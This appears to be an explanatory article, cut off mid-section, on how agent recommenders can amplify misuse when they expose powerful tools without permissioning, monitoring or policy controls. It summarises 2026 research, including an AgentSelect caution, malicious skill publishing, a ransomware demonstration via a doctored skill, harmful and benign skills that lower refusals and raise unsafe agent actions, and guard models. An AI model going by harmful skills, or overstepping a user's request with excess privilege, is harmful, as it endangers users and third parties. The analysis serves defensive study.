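# Risks of agent recommenders that expose powerful tools without permissioning, monitoring or policy controls

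## Agent recommenders, tools and the three safeguards

An agent recommender takes a request written in ordinary language and returns a short list of ready-to-run AI agents, ranked by how well they fit the request. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, which carries out a task in several steps. At each step, the model chooses an action, software outside the model performs it, and the result comes back as text that the model uses to choose the next action. Several research groups built and tested such recommenders in 2026. A recommender that ranks agents only by usefulness can offer one with powerful tools to someone who means harm, or to an honest user whose agent then does more than the user asked.

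### Agents, tools and skills

A tool is a function that an agent can call to read data or change something outside itself, such as querying a database, sending an email or running code. The model only produces text. To call a tool, it writes a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs, and a separate program carries out the message or refuses it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could fail, relies heavily on this separation. In its account, a model that can describe an action can't necessarily perform it, and credentials held outside the model determine which operations can go through. The same model can therefore be close to harmless in one installation and dangerous in another. A tool's privilege is what it can read, change or delete, for how long and on whose behalf.

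Developers once had to connect each AI application to each tool separately. For M applications and N tools, this took up to M × N pieces of connecting code (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, removes most of this work. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes servers, which offer data or functions, and clients, the AI applications that connect to them. A client requests a server's list of tools and passes it to the model. Each entry has a name, a specification of the inputs and usually a plain-language description. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the conversation.

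A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. The only required file, SKILL.md, has a header with a name and a description, followed by instructions in free text, so people who cannot program can write a skill. Li and colleagues describe three stages of loading. At the start, the agent reads only the name and description of every installed skill. When the model judges a skill relevant to the request, it reads the full instructions. It opens further files or runs scripts only when those instructions call for them. This saves space but hides the scripts' code from the model, which receives only their output.

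### Why people and models need a recommender

A recommender chooses from a collection called a catalogue. A marketplace is a catalogue open to outside publishers, who list agents, tools or skills there. The operator is whoever runs the marketplace or the recommender. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adapting Embedding Models for Agent Capability Retrieval* that open marketplaces increasingly put agents, skills and bundles of tools behind a single search box. A person who wants a recording transcribed with speaker labels may get any of these, and has no reason to care which.

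People need help choosing an agent because models and tools can be combined in so many ways. In *AgentSelect*, a benchmark for agent recommenders, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a "jungle of configurations" in which users must pick a model, assemble tools that work with it and decide how the whole agent should run, with little guidance. They describe an agent by a capability profile (M, T), where M is the language model and T is the set of tools it can call. Ten models and twenty tools allow 10 × 2²⁰ profiles, or about ten million, most of them useless. A marketplace of ready-made agents offers far fewer options, but users of MuleRun, the marketplace that Shi and colleagues used as a test case, still face hundreds of candidates.

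A related difficulty is that models can take in only so much text at once. In *ToolSearcher*, a method for training models to search large tool collections, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) note that the documentation for all available tools would not fit, so an agent has to search. Their measurements also suggest that a longer list can hurt even when it fits. They varied how many tool descriptions each search returned to a small model and scored its final choice by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses a needed tool or picks a wrong one. F1 rose slightly from 0.531 with 5 descriptions to 0.540 with 20, then dropped to 0.412 with 40. With the same small model, F1 was also lower for a larger collection, at 0.531 for 16,000 tools compared with 0.700 for about 4,000.

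In some designs, no person sees the list. *From Intent to Execution* (2026) describes a system in which a planner splits a job into subtasks and a recommender assigns each one to an agent from a registry by comparing the subtask with the agents' descriptions. Each registry entry holds a name, a description, constraints, and performance figures such as accuracy and cost. Software can generate the registry from the vendors' documentation, in which case the vendors' wording strongly influences which agent runs.

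Chen and colleagues state that their profiles do not encode safety or permission boundaries, cost, memory or the environment in which a skill runs. A ranker that works from such profiles can compare what agents are able to do, but it has no information about which agents should be allowed to do it.

### One request, three agents

Suppose a user types "find outdated software on our office machines" and three agents in the catalogue fit. Agent A can only read an inventory, a list the company already keeps of the programs on each computer. Agent B can also scan the network, sending probes to each machine to learn what is running on it. Agent C can do both and also has a remote shell with administrator rights, which gives it a command line on every machine to install, change or delete almost anything. If the recommender ranks agents only by usefulness, it may well put agent C first, because C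 can check machines missing from the inventory and install the updates the user will probably want next.

That request could come from an administrator or from an intruder in the office network, and its wording doesn't show which. What an intruder gains depends on which agent answers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that read-only access to databases prevents direct modification, but harm is still possible if the output influences people or reaches systems with wider permissions. The same applies to agent A, which won't let the intruder change anything but will provide a list of the machines that are easiest to attack. Agent C would also let the intruder carry out the attack in the same session.

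Agent C has the same profile (M, T) whether it runs on administrator credentials stored by the operator or on the user's own credentials, but the risk differs. If it runs on the administrator credentials, anyone who can reach the recommender can use them through the agent. If it runs on the user's, an intruder gets only the access that the stolen account already had.

### The caution in AgentSelect and its successors

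Shi and colleagues write in the impact statement of AgentSelect that they expect recommenders to help everyday users by reducing the expertise needed to put together an agent. They add that better selection "may also amplify misuse if powerful tools are exposed without appropriate safeguards", and that responsible systems should pair recommenders with tool permissioning, monitoring and policy controls.

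This is a caution that the paper did not test. Its experiments measured how well different rankers find suitable agents for a request and whether the rankings carry over to a real marketplace, but they did not measure misuse. A direct test would keep the catalogue and its tools fixed, vary only the quality of the ranking, and count how often people with harmful aims succeeded. The caution is also conditional ("may", "if"), so finding that a well-guarded recommender did no harm would not be evidence against it.

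Later papers on choosing tools and skills give similar warnings. *Group of Skills* (2026), on retrieving skills from a library, warns most directly that retrieval can amplify unsafe skills already in the library, and that its method neither filters them out nor prevents misuse. It calls for curation of the library, policy checks and monitoring of each task. In *ToolSearcher* (September 2026), Dai and colleagues warn that people could use more capable agents to automate harmful actions. They ask for access control on tools, human supervision where the stakes are high, and sandboxed execution, which means running tools in an isolated environment. *CIPO* (2026), which trains agents to choose between single tools and ready-made sequences of them, warns that these sequences may hide their intermediate steps. It recommends measures including human approval and logging wherever a wrong call could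 cause material harm.

In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present CITA, a method that estimates before each call how likely a tool is to lead to a finished task. They worry less about bad intentions than about incorrect calls, which can have unwanted effects because tools reach files, databases and other systems. They note that better choices do not replace controls in the environment, including permissions, execution logs, human confirmation of irreversible actions and policies that restrict sensitive tools.

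This agreement is easy to overstate, because machine-learning conferences ask for such statements. The NeurIPS checklist, which Dai and colleagues filled in, has an item on negative societal impacts. In the same checklist, they answered that safeguards for releasing high-risk models or data did not apply to their work, because training a model to select tools posed no such risk. The two answers are compatible, since the first concerns agents in use and the second concerns the release of research material. The warnings reflect what researchers in the field consider plausible, but even repeated warnings are not measurements of the risk.

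### What each safeguard decides

Tool permissioning means deciding which tools an agent may use, for which user and task, and enforcing that decision. The usual standard is least privilege, which gives a task only the authority it needs. For the request about outdated software, this would normally mean agent A, perhaps agent B, and no remote shell. The check can happen before the model chooses a tool. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server vary its list of tools according to the authorisation sent with the request, so a caller without the right permission never receives the entry for the shell.

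Monitoring means recording what agents and tools do and examining those records, so that somebody can find misuse and stop it. In the office, monitoring would show that an agent with permission to scan twenty machines had also started scanning the payroll server, or that an account normally used to request holiday forms was now being used to request network scans.

Policy controls are the enforced rules that an operator, an organisation or a state sets on which tools a catalogue may offer, to whom and for what purpose. For example, a company's security team might decide that only two named administrators can use an agent with a remote shell. The permission check then applies that rule to each call, and the logs show whether it was followed. Without the rule, the permission check can only apply a developer's defaults.

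MCP leaves much of this to whoever builds the application. Servers *must* implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. Clients *should* ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and *should* log the use of tools. Because "should" marks a recommendation in technical standards, an application that does neither can still conform to the protocol.

### Three routes to harm

The phrase "amplify misuse" most readily suggests a user who means harm. In this case, the recommender works as its designers intended and the agent does what the user asked, so the user doesn't need to exploit faulty software or deceive the model.

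A malicious publisher can list an agent or skill that serves the publisher at the user's expense. *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, assumes an attacker who can publish under any identity, change a skill after people have installed it, and write the description that both the user and the agent rely on when choosing it. The publisher of agent B could word its entry to match requests about outdated software and have the agent send a copy of every scan elsewhere. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated live ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment, running from a doctored skill. The user's single approval had given the skill lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections.

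The remaining route involves no intent to cause harm. An administrator asks for outdated software to be found, the recommender supplies agent C, and the agent then removes an old program that the accounts department still needs. This is not misuse, so the AgentSelect caution does not strictly cover it, but the warning in *Choosing Before Acting* does. In a pilot analysis for that paper, 95% of failed runs still could not be rescued after the agent went back one step, and 76% after it went back four. Those figures concern unfinished benchmark tasks, not damage, but they suggest that a wrong call is often hard to put right.

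Excess authority is also easy to grant by accident. A skill's header can include an "allowed-tools" field listing the tools the skill may use, but the standard does not require software to enforce it. Li, Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applies the field when authorising tool use, but the company's kit for building agents does not read it. A skill that is restricted in one application can therefore run in another with all the authority the host application allows.

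The routes need different defences. An identity check may stop the intruder, unless the intruder has stolen an administrator's account. It does not restrict agent C when the real administrator uses it, because the administrator passes the check, so the agent's access has to be limited according to the task. Neither measure detects a publisher's tampering with agent B. That requires screening (checking a catalogue entry for harmful content before or after it is listed) and monitoring what the agent does once it runs.

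## How a recommender ranks agents

Ranking begins with the text of a request, which Shi and colleagues call Q. The recommender draws a candidate set A(Q) from the catalogue, gives each agent in that set a score s(Q, A), and shows the k agents with the highest scores. The score is an estimate of how useful the agent would be for the request. In symbols, the user sees

Top-k({ s(Q, A) : A ∈ A(Q) })

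where A stands for any agent, not only agent A from the office example. If the request is "find outdated software on our office machines" and k is 1, everything depends on whether the inventory reader or the agent with the remote shell has the higher score.

The candidate set exists mainly for speed. A language model that reads a request and an agent's profile together tends to judge the match well, but doing this for every agent in a large catalogue would take too long. The recommender in *From Intent to Execution*, built by researchers at Cisco, therefore runs a fast search first and has a language model reorder the results. In a test with 199 tools, reordering raised the share of requests for which the right tool came first from 63% to 73%, but lowered the share for which it was in the top five from 87% to 82%. An operator could also use the candidate step to exclude agents that the user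 has no permission to run, since only candidates can appear in the final list.

### Comparing a request with a profile

The fast search often relies on a two-tower model. One encoder (the first "tower") turns the text of the request into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for the text of each item. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) defines the usual score as the inner product of the two vectors. For agents, this gives

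s(Q, A) = z_Q · z_A

where z_Q is the vector of the request and z_A the vector of the profile. To calculate it, the system multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The profile vectors don't depend on the request, so the operator can compute them in advance. *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026) describes the price of this speed: the encoders process the two texts separately, and the texts meet only in the final calculation.

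Suppose each vector had only two numbers, the first high for text about finding software and the second high for text about changing it. (Real vectors have far more numbers, without such neat meanings.) Let the request be (0.9, 0.3), agent A (0.9, 0.1) and agent C (0.8, 0.6). Agent A scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84. Agent C scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.90 and comes first. Some systems instead use cosine similarity, which removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Agent A then scores 0.98 and agent C 0.95, so the order reverses. In this example, the choice of scoring method, which has nothing to do with safety, decides whether the shell comes first.

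In AgentSelect, the text of a profile (M, T) consists of the model's name and the name and description of each tool. The rankers also receive an identifier, or fixed label, for each model and tool. Shi and colleagues tried two-tower models with different ways of encoding the text. The simplest, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. A more complex version used BGE-M3, a language model trained to represent the meaning of texts as vectors.

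### What the AgentSelect data contain

AgentSelect has 111,179 requests, 107,721 agents and 251,103 positive pairs, each recording that an agent suits a request. The pairs don't show whether an agent would be a dangerous choice or has more tools than the task needs. During training, an agent not paired with a request counts as a worse match than one that is, whether it is useless for the task or merely unlabelled.

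The data come in three parts. The first has 23,073 requests and 231 agents, which are models without tools. For each request, the models that did best in existing tests count as suitable. The second has 76,197 requests from tests of tool use, each paired with the tools that the test treats as correct but with no particular model. The third has 11,909 requests and 59,541 agents, and is the only part whose agents have both a model and tools. Software assembled these agents by retrieving models and tools that seemed to fit each request, and a language model checked that the combinations were plausible. Nobody ran the agents to determine which ones suited a request.

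Shi and colleagues gave each ranker 1,000 candidates per request and measured recall, the share of suitable agents that appeared in its top ten. The BGE-M3 two-tower model had a recall of 99.2% on the second part and 90.0% on the third. Matrix factorisation, an older method that relies on which agents suited earlier requests, had a recall of 93.0% on the first part but only 14.1% on the second and 0% on the third. Most agents in the second and third parts suit only one or a few requests, so there is little history to learn from and the ranker has to rely on the text.

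The results for the third part need some caution because retrieval software chose the agents that count as correct. A high score therefore partly reflects how well one retrieval model predicts another's choices.

A further test on the third part examined which information the ranker used. It measured nDCG, which is higher when suitable agents are closer to the top and reaches 1 for a perfect order. nDCG was 0.934 with all the information, 0.926 without any identifiers, 0.869 with only the tools' identifiers and 0.614 with only the model's. The tools are therefore much more informative for ranking than the model. They also determine what an agent can read or change, which makes them the most important part of the profile for risk as well as for ranking.

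### From the benchmark to a marketplace

Shi and colleagues tested whether training on AgentSelect carried over to a real catalogue, the MuleRun agent marketplace. They compared EasyRec, an existing text-matching model, with a version they had tuned on AgentSelect. The tuned model ranked the correct agent first in 40.0% of cases, compared with 35.6% for the original, and in the top ten in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.9%.

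The test covered only a sample of the marketplace's agents. The researchers inferred five to ten tools for each agent from its public description and assumed that every agent ran on the same model, GPT-5. They also wrote each request to point clearly to one agent. One request was for a cyberpunk portrait of the user's dog, and the correct answer was an agent called Mecha Pet. People who don't know the catalogue write vaguer requests, which several agents may be able to handle.

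Chen and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, later ran a larger version of the test with 59 agents and 972 requests. Tuning the same model raised the share of correct first places from 63.0% to 73.1%, and the share in the top ten from 86.2% to 89.7%. The untuned model had scored only 35.6% in the earlier test, so the absolute figures depend heavily on which agents and requests the researchers choose. The improvement from tuning is more dependable, because it also appeared with two other text-matching models and in a separate test on 50 skills from the marketplace ClawHub.

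In these tests, a match counts as a success regardless of what the agent can do. In the ClawHub test, one request was to trash promotional emails older than 30 days, and the correct answer was a skill that can delete emails in bulk. A better ranker finds that skill more often, which helps the mailbox's owner but would also help someone who had broken into the account.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether higher-ranked agents produced better results. For 200 requests, they took the agents that a two-tower model had ranked 1st, 4th, 7th, 10th and 13th, ran them with simulated tools, and had people and a language model compare the results. They kept only the requests for which all five agents gave usable results. The recommender's first choice performed best in 36.4% of cases, compared with 23.6% for a random order. The uncertainty ranges overlap (24% to 49% and 13% to 35%), so the evidence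 that the first choice is the best performer more often than chance is weak. The full ranking, however, agreed with the results more than chance would explain. Because the tools were simulated, the agents could not damage anything, and the researchers did not examine whether they tried to do more than the request required.

### What the score leaves out

An online shop's recommender usually has a record of what each customer bought before. AgentSelect assumes "no persistent user identity or long-term history" and treats the request as a complete account of what the user wants. An administrator and an intruder who type the same words therefore get the same list, unless the operator has given them different sets of candidate agents.

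The score also has no term for privilege or harm. It estimates usefulness, and the training data contain no example of an agent that is useful but too powerful. A ranker could learn to avoid powerful tools only by accident, for instance if their descriptions matched fewer requests.

Besides the profile (M, T), Shi and colleagues store a runtime configuration C for each agent, so that other software can start it. Their example of C specifies whether the agent keeps the chat history, what it remembers about the user and which knowledge base it can consult. They do not use C in training because it differs between frameworks and is often missing. Permission settings would presumably also belong in C. The example contains none, but this inference fits the later statement by Chen and colleagues that their profiles do not encode permission boundaries. If the inference is right, two copies of an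 agent get the same score even if one asks for approval before every command and the other never asks.

In Cisco's design, described in *From Intent to Execution*, the search and reordering stages find the best match for a task without considering the user's constraints on security, safety, cost or speed. An optional third stage, the "critique", can take these into account and advise the planner. Adding security preferences to the reordering model's instructions may not be enough, because in the paper's tests these models favoured cheaper agents even when told to prefer expensive ones. The tests used GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

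Risk can also go into the score itself. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, rank individual tools by

s(q, t) = relevance(q, t) − λ × risk(t)

where q is the request, t is a tool and λ sets how heavily risk counts. They rated 6,108 tools from 1 (read-only, with no access to sensitive data) to 5 (capable of large-scale harm). Three language models proposed the ratings, and the researchers settled the larger disagreements.

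On a collection of 2,032 tools, an existing search model gave 17.6% of its top-five places to tools rated 3 or higher for risk. When Li and colleagues trained a ranker for relevance alone, nDCG rose from 0.429 to 0.558, but the share of these riskier tools also rose, to 18.8%. The share of tools rated 4 or 5 rose from 7.8% to 9.7%. The increase is small, and the experiment counted the tools offered rather than any resulting harm, but it matches the direction suggested by the AgentSelect caution. Adding a risk term with λ = 0.1 reduced the share of tools rated 3 or higher to 13.8% and lowered nDCG only slightly, to 0.551.

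The risk term made the recommender less likely to suggest powerful tools to people who needed them. Among requests that required a tool rated 3 or higher, the share with at least one such tool in the top five fell from 66.0% to 50.6%. The penalty depends only on the tool, so it applies equally to administrators and intruders. The ratings are also rough. A human expert who independently rated 150 of the tools chose exactly the same level for 60% of them.

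In the office example, suppose agents A and C have relevance scores of 0.84 and 0.90, and that agent A is rated 1 and agent C's shell is rated 4. Those ratings become 0 and 0.75 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.1, agent A's score stays at 0.84 and agent C's drops to 0.90 − 0.075 = 0.825, so agent A ranks first. An administrator who needs to install updates can still find agent C further down.

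### Adding and removing tools

Without a risk term, a ranker might still favour agents with few unnecessary tools, because extra tools make the profile a poorer match. An experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some evidence about this. They took 100 requests, each with an agent that had everything the task needed, changed one thing about each agent and compared its scores before and after. They repeated the experiment five times.

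| Change to the agent | Average fall in score (spread over five runs) | Average places lost | Original agent scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a key tool | 0.054 (0.034) | 1.8 | 64% |
| Remove a secondary tool | 0.060 (0.019) | 1.7 | 64% |
| Add an irrelevant tool | 0.083 (0.020) | 2.5 | 84% |
| Add a redundant tool | −0.029 (0.039) | −0.1 | 44% |
| Swap in a lower-ranked model | 0.024 (0.004) | 1.3 | 92% |

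An irrelevant tool lowered the score in most cases and moved the agent down two or three places. A redundant tool, which repeats something the agent can already do, had no reliable effect. The negative number means that the score rose by 0.029 on average, which is less than the spread of 0.039. The original agent scored higher in 44% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Shi and colleagues consider this result desirable for matching capabilities, because a redundant tool does not change what the agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, however, someone should remove any tool the agent does not need for the task, or choose another agent. The experiment suggests that the ranker helps only partly with this, because it tends to rank an agent lower when its extra tools are unrelated to the request, but not when they are on the same subject.

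The experiment cannot show how the ranker treats dangerous tools, because it varied how well a tool fitted the request, not how much authority the tool carried. A second read-only inventory tool and a shell that can also list installed programs might both count as redundant, although only the shell can delete anything. The experiment also tested only one ranker, and the results were noisy. Even when a key tool was removed, the original agent ranked above the altered version in only 64% of cases.

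Agent C has two tools that agent A lacks, a network scanner and a remote shell. The scanner is clearly relevant to finding outdated software, but the shell is harder to classify. If the publisher describes the shell as a way to "run any command on a remote computer", the ranker may treat it as irrelevant and move agent C down. If the publisher instead writes "check and update software on office computers", the description resembles the request and probably won't lower agent C's rank. The shell has the same authority in both cases, so the order of agents A and C may depend on the publisher's wording, which a dishonest publisher could exploit.

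### What descriptions promise and what agents do

Even an honest description may be a poor guide to performance. Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentSearchBench* with 9,759 agents from public platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Google Cloud Marketplace. They wrote 2,952 concrete tasks and, for each one, ran the 20 agents whose documentation seemed to fit best, which took 66,740 runs. A language model scored each result from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as success. In a check of 500 runs, its verdicts matched those of human experts about 97% of the time.

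Search methods then looked for suitable agents using only the agents' descriptions. ToolRet, a method designed for finding tools, did best on the concrete tasks. For 57.5% of them, its first twenty results included a successful agent for every part of the task. With broad goals, such as monitoring and comparing news sources, this figure fell to 3.4%. The broad goals were a stricter test, since each stood for about ten concrete tasks and the twenty results had to cover them all. But people often start with a broad goal when they look for an agent.

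In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues had ranking models order the 20 best-performing agents for each task. GPT-5.2 reached an nDCG of 0.646 over the first five places for concrete tasks and 0.647 for broad goals, where a random order scored 0.510 and 0.483 respectively. A perfect order scores 1, so GPT-5.2 closed only between a quarter and a third of the gap between chance and perfection by reading the agents' descriptions. One small ranking model did slightly worse than chance on the concrete tasks.

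Descriptions can also leave out some of what an agent can do. Some agents succeeded at tasks that their documentation did not mention, and Wu and colleagues gave these successes less weight because they considered them less reliable. Such abilities are a security problem even when they work well, because a person who approves an agent based on its description does not know about them. Some of them may appear in the agent's tool list. One entry in the collection, a free agent that advises on Java coding standards, has a web browser, an image generator and Python among its tools.

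The researchers also tried running the agents as part of the ranking, which they call probing. A language model writes a trial question, each candidate answers it, and the quality of the answers is used as an extra ranking signal. The paper says that this can "substantially improve ranking quality", but the measured gains were small. On 100 broad goals, probing improved the top-five rankings of three of the four ranking models by 0.4% to 1.6%, but made GPT-5.2's 2.7% worse. All four models' top-ten rankings improved, by less than 0.7%. Probing helped more when the candidates' answers differed clearly in quality. Adding examples of use to the searchable text, which takes less computation, also improved most of the search methods.

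Probing could reveal that an agent does more than its description says, but these trial questions tested only the quality of the answers. Probing also requires running every candidate before anyone has chosen one. Agent C would have shell access during the trial, so the operator would need to test it on an isolated copy of the network or with simulated tools.

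## How better selection can increase misuse

A ranker that finds suitable agents more often will also do so for people with harmful aims, but they need more than a suitable agent to succeed. For example, the intruder in the office network who asks for outdated software first needs the recommender to show an agent that can do what they want, such as agent B with its network scanner or agent C with its remote shell. The agent's model must then comply with the request, and its calls must pass any permission checks. Finally, the agent has to finish the job, which agents often fail to do even for honest users.

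### A model of misuse

A simple formula describes this chain:

H = N × f × (1 − r) × s

H is the number of harmful tasks that people complete, and N is the number they attempt. f is the chance that the recommender shows a capable agent. Of the attempts that reach such an agent, r is the share that the agent refuses or a control blocks, and s is the chance that a remaining attempt succeeds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that N = 1,000, f = 0.6, r = 0.5 and s = 0.4. Then H = 1,000 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 120 completed tasks. If a better ranker raises f to 0.8 and nothing else changes, f and H both rise by a third, which brings H to 160. To cancel the increase, r would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.625.

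If a permission check stops three quarters of the attempts that got past the refusals, the better ranker's total falls from 160 harmful tasks to 40, well below the 120 that the weaker ranker allowed without a check. The better ranker still increases harm by a third, but that means 10 more tasks with the check (40 compared with 30) and 40 more without it. This fits the conditional wording of the AgentSelect caution.

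N may also change. If recommenders make agents accessible to people with less expertise, as Shi and colleagues hope, some of the new users will have harmful aims. If N grows to 1,500, the better ranker leads to 240 completed tasks without the permission check and 60 with it. Vetting users could bring N back down.

The formula counts every completed task equally, whether it copies a contact list or disables a hospital network. It also holds r and s fixed as f changes, but the agent or skill that a recommender picks could affect how readily the model refuses and how well it performs. Experiments with skills give some evidence about this.

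### Harmful skills and refusals

The nearest measurement of f comes from the reranking experiment by Li, Yu and colleagues, where training for relevance slightly raised the share of riskier tools in the top five. A higher f matters only if the catalogue contains something that serves a harmful aim. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues looked for such entries among 98,440 skills from two public marketplaces, ClawHub and Skills.Rest. They defined a harmful skill as one whose intended use breaks the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. The user of such a skill is the attacker, and the victim is someone else.

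A language model rated the skills and classed 4,858 of them, or 4.9%, as harmful. The most common categories were cyberattacks (1,134 skills), privacy violations (962) and fraud (926). This total is rough, partly because about a third of these skills are for uses such as medical or financial advice, which the policies allow if a qualified person reviews the output. The researchers counted these skills as harmful when they didn't require that review. Also, in a sample that two people checked by hand, about a quarter of the skills above the cut-off were not harmful. On ClawHub, the median harmful skill had 261 downloads, compared with 229 for the others.

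Jiang and colleagues then tested how harmful skills affect refusals. Of the 200 skills they used, 138 came from the marketplaces, and they wrote the other 62 for categories with too few real examples. Six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, responded to requests with and without the matching skill. The harm score runs from 0, for a refusal or a harmless answer, to 1.

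| What the model received | Refusals, all 200 skills | Refusals, 130 prohibited skills | Average harm score, all 200 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request and no skill | 59.6% | 91.3% | 0.27 |
| The same request and a matching skill | 42.4% | 65.0% | 0.47 |
| The skill and a request to plan its intended use | 9.8% | 14.7% | 0.76 |

The prohibited skills serve purposes that the policies forbid outright, such as cyberattacks or fraud. For these, a matching skill raised the share of harmful requests that got past the model from 8.7% to 35.0%. The remaining 70 skills concern advice and decisions that the policies permit with human review, and the models almost never refused such requests, with or without a skill.

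If this carries over to recommenders, finding the right skill could increase misuse in two ways, by raising f and by lowering r. In the invented example, a ranker that raised f from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowered r from 0.5 to 0.4 would lead to 192 completed tasks, compared with 160 if r stayed at 0.5.

In the planning requests, for half of the combinations of a prohibited skill and a model, the model wrote the plan when the user asked only for the skill's intended use but refused when the user stated a harmful task. The opposite happened in 0.1% of combinations. The models could evidently detect the harm when the user stated it. Somebody who picks a harmful skill from a marketplace may never need to state the harm, because the publisher has already described the skill's purpose.

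Refusals also depended heavily on the model. With a matching skill loaded, GPT-5.4-Mini refused 99% of the requests in the prohibited categories, while GPT-4o refused 26%. GPT-5.4-Mini was also the judge in these tests, although its verdicts on refusals matched human reviewers' verdicts for 92% of 99 sampled responses. The model M in an agent's profile could therefore change r a lot, even though it had little influence on the ranking in AgentSelect.

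The agents in the experiment only wrote plans and did not carry them out, so the results contain no information about s. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum, and models that reason first might refuse more often. They compared a matching skill with no skill, which is a much larger difference than between a good recommender and a mediocre one.

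### Skills with no harmful content

Even if an operator removes harmful skills from the catalogue, ordinary ones can have a similar effect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*. A benign skill in their experiments describes a legitimate procedure, such as editing a picture and posting it, or changing a server's settings and restarting it. It contains no harmful goal or deliberately unsafe instructions.

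The researchers tested five fairly small models (Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-24B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-5.4-nano) on pairs of related requests, one harmless and one harmful. They ran each request twice, once without skills and once with the three skills that best matched it, and kept the model, tools, permissions and starting conditions the same. The pairs came from three benchmarks: SafeAgentBench, where the agent controls a simulated household robot; AgentHarm, where it uses online services and other tools; and LPS-Bench, where it does computer tasks through MCP tools.

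Accuracy in this study is the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed correctly. The unsafe action rate is the share of runs on harmful requests in which the agent carried out at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules, even if it did not finish the task. Calls that a control blocked beforehand do not count. Zhang and colleagues measured completed harmful tasks separately. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from their results.

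| Benchmark | Accuracy, without → with skills | Unsafe action rate | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 64.1% → 71.5% | 55.2% → 70.9% | 32.6% → 44.7% |
| AgentHarm | 64.6% → 75.4% | 24.7% → 30.9% | 10.3% → 12.7% |
| LPS-Bench | 32.3% → 45.0% | 49.5% → 58.5% | 33.0% → 37.0% |

When agents used skills drawn from their own earlier successes, accuracy and the unsafe action rate both rose by 10.3 percentage points on average. With skills written by experts, accuracy rose by 8.7 points and the unsafe action rate by 12.7.

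The averages overstate the danger from people with harmful aims, because the largest increases came from the household robot. One request was to microwave a mobile phone, which the agent refused without skills but carried out with them. AgentHarm, which includes fraud, cybercrime and harassment, is closer to the misuse relevant to a marketplace. Completed harmful tasks on that benchmark rose by only 2.4 points, although this was nearly a quarter more than the low starting figure.

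These results suggest a lower r more than a higher s. Across all three benchmarks, agents completed about 59% of the harmful tasks on which they had taken an unsafe action, both with and without skills. The skills made agents more likely to start on something harmful but, on average, no more likely to finish once they had started. The split is only approximate, because these figures don't distinguish an agent that fails before it takes any action from one that refuses.

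One of the experiments comes close to testing better selection. Zhang and colleagues kept the harmful requests and the collection of skills fixed and changed only how they chose the skills. The average unsafe action rate was 43.1% without skills, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 53.4% with the best-matching skills. Matching skills produced a higher rate than random ones for every model on every benchmark. Unrelated text of the same length gave a rate of 39.1%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. Skills made little difference here unless they suited the request, and a recommender's purpose is to find skills that do.

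Real recommenders differ from one another much less than a good search differs from a random draw. On MuleRun, tuning a ranker raised the share of correct first choices by 4.4 points in the smaller test and 10.1 points in the larger one. If the unsafe action rate were ten points higher after a correct choice than after a wrong one, this tuning would raise the overall rate by about half a point to one point. This rough calculation uses a figure for skills to estimate an effect for agents. It could be too low, because choosing a better agent also changes the user's tools, while the skills experiment kept the same tools throughout.

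Making the skills themselves more useful had a similar side effect. Over 100 rounds, a language model revised each collection and kept only changes that improved results on harmless tasks. Accuracy rose by 9.6 points on average, but the unsafe action rate also rose by 4.9 points and harmful task completion by 5.4. Training a ranker only on which agents suit a request similarly leaves out whether the request is harmful.

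The step-by-step instructions in the skills seem to matter most. When Zhang and colleagues deleted them and left the descriptions, Qwen3-30B's unsafe action rate fell from 30.7% to 16.8% on AgentHarm, and it also fell on the other two benchmarks. Deleting the descriptions and keeping the instructions had no consistent effect.

The researchers also tested a guard, a separate language-model check that reads the request and each proposed call, then allows the call or ends the run. For Qwen3-30B with skills, the guard reduced completed harmful tasks from 13.9% to 2.0% on AgentHarm, from 55.4% to 3.1% on LPS-Bench and from 52.7% to 28.7% on SafeAgentBench. The invented permission check, which stops three quarters of attempts, falls within this range of reductions. The guard lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on average, but agents with skills and the guard still did better on harmless tasks than agents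 with neither.

A guard of this kind judges what the user wants to do rather than what they are allowed to do, so it could succeed or fail in different cases from a permission check. Either control protects other people only if the attacker can't switch it off. An operator that runs the agents itself can enforce the control, but someone who downloads a skill and runs it at home with an open model can leave it out.

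### When the user is honest

The formula leaves out honest users, but a bad choice of skill can harm them too. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) collected 263 public marketplace skills with hidden or excessive actions. It gave each one to agents in an isolated environment, with an ordinary request that the agents could complete safely.

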